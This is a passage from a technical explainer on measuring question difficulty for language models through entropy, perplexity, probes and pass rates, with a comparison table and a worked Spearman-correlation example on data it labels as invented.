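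| Training method | Accuracy, Qwen 3B | Tokens | Accuracy, Phi-4-mini | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 40% | 3,000 | 46% | 3,000 |
| Worked solutions for the hardest third | 51% | 801,000 | 60% | 534,000 |
| Worked solutions for the two easier thirds | 47% | 1,158,000 | 58% | 951,000 |
| Worked solutions for everything | 49% | 1,957,000 | 62% | 1,482,000 |

Using worked solutions for only the hardest third of questions gave about the same accuracy as using them for every question, with roughly 60% fewer tokens. Using them for the easier questions helped almost as much, so most of the gain over training on answers alone came from having worked solutions at all. The study didn't try worked solutions for a random third, so it is unclear how much sorting by entropy contributed.

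The sorting also depends on the models answering directly. When they reasoned first, the AUROC of the answer's entropy fell from 0.72 to 0.68 for Qwen and to 0.61 for Phi-4-mini. This fits the earlier evidence that written reasoning makes a model look certain of whatever it concludes. The researchers warn that a model can have low entropy when it is making something up, so some hard questions get sorted as easy.

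### Cost, access and labels

The choice between these measures often depends on what is available. The table also includes agreement among sampled answers, covered earlier.

| Measure | Work for each new question | Access to the model | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the question | One pass over the question | Probabilities of the question's tokens | None |
| Perplexity of the own answer | One answer | Probability of each chosen token | None |
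| Perplexity of a reference answer | One pass over question and answer | Probabilities of supplied text | The reference answer |
| Internal Confidence | One pass over the question | Internal states | None |
| Probe | One pass over the question | Internal states | Human ratings or graded answers, for training |
| Entropy-trace classifier | One answer | The 20 largest probabilities at each token | Graded answers, for training |
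| Edit distance | One answer | Text only | Up to 200 correct solutions per template |
| Internal-state distance | One answer | Internal states | Up to 200 correct solutions per template |
| Agreement among answers | About ten answers | Text only | None |
| Pass rate | Ten or more answers | Text only | The correct answer or a checker |
| Human rating | An expert's time | None | None |

If a closed model returns no token probabilities, researchers can use only human ratings and measures based on text alone. Even if a measure can be calculated without labels, researchers still need some labels to set a threshold or check whether it works on the questions at hand.

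### Checking perplexity against the pass rate

A developer can test whether perplexity works for a particular use with a sample of questions that have known answers:

1. Choose questions typical of the intended use.
2. Have the model answer each one 20 times with its usual settings, and calculate the pass rate.
3. Generate one more answer to each question and record its perplexity, since there will be only one answer in ordinary use.
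4. Rank the questions by perplexity and by pass rate, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.
5. Do the same for the length of the answer, which costs nothing to measure.

Here are invented results for eight questions:

| Question | Perplexity | Length in tokens | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.02 | 60 | 100% |
| B | 1.04 | 40 | 90% |
| C | 1.05 | 150 | 20% |
| D | 1.10 | 55 | 80% |
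| E | 1.18 | 180 | 70% |
| F | 1.30 | 120 | 40% |
| G | 1.45 | 85 | 95% |
| H | 1.60 | 310 | 10% |

Spearman's rank correlation is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of questions and d is the difference between a question's two ranks. Question C has the third-lowest perplexity but is only the seventh easiest by pass rate, so its d is 4. For G, d is 5, for B it is 1, and for the rest it is 0. The squares add up to 42, and the correlation is 1 − 252/504 = 0.5.

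Questions C and G cause nearly all the disagreement, so the developer should read the model's answers to them. The model might be confidently repeating a misconception in its answer to C, and G might have several correct answers. The rankings would match perfectly without these two questions, but the developer shouldn't drop them, because real users will ask similar ones.

A program that accepts only answers with a perplexity below 1.2 would keep questions A to E from the sample. Their average pass rate is 72%, compared with 63% for all eight questions. The threshold improves accuracy somewhat, but it still accepts C and rejects G.

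Answer length has a correlation of 0.74 with difficulty here, which is stronger than perplexity's. The developer should check whether perplexity still helps predict difficulty among answers of similar length. If it doesn't, there is no reason to use it.

Eight questions are enough to show the arithmetic but not to reach a conclusion. With eight, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. With 100, the range narrows to about 0.3 to 0.6. The pass rates are also uncertain, since a model with a true pass rate of 70% on a question can easily pass 50% or 90% of 20 attempts.

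If the sample mixes several kinds of question, the developer should also calculate the correlation within each kind. As with the templates, the overall correlation can look strong just because perplexity separates easy kinds from hard ones.
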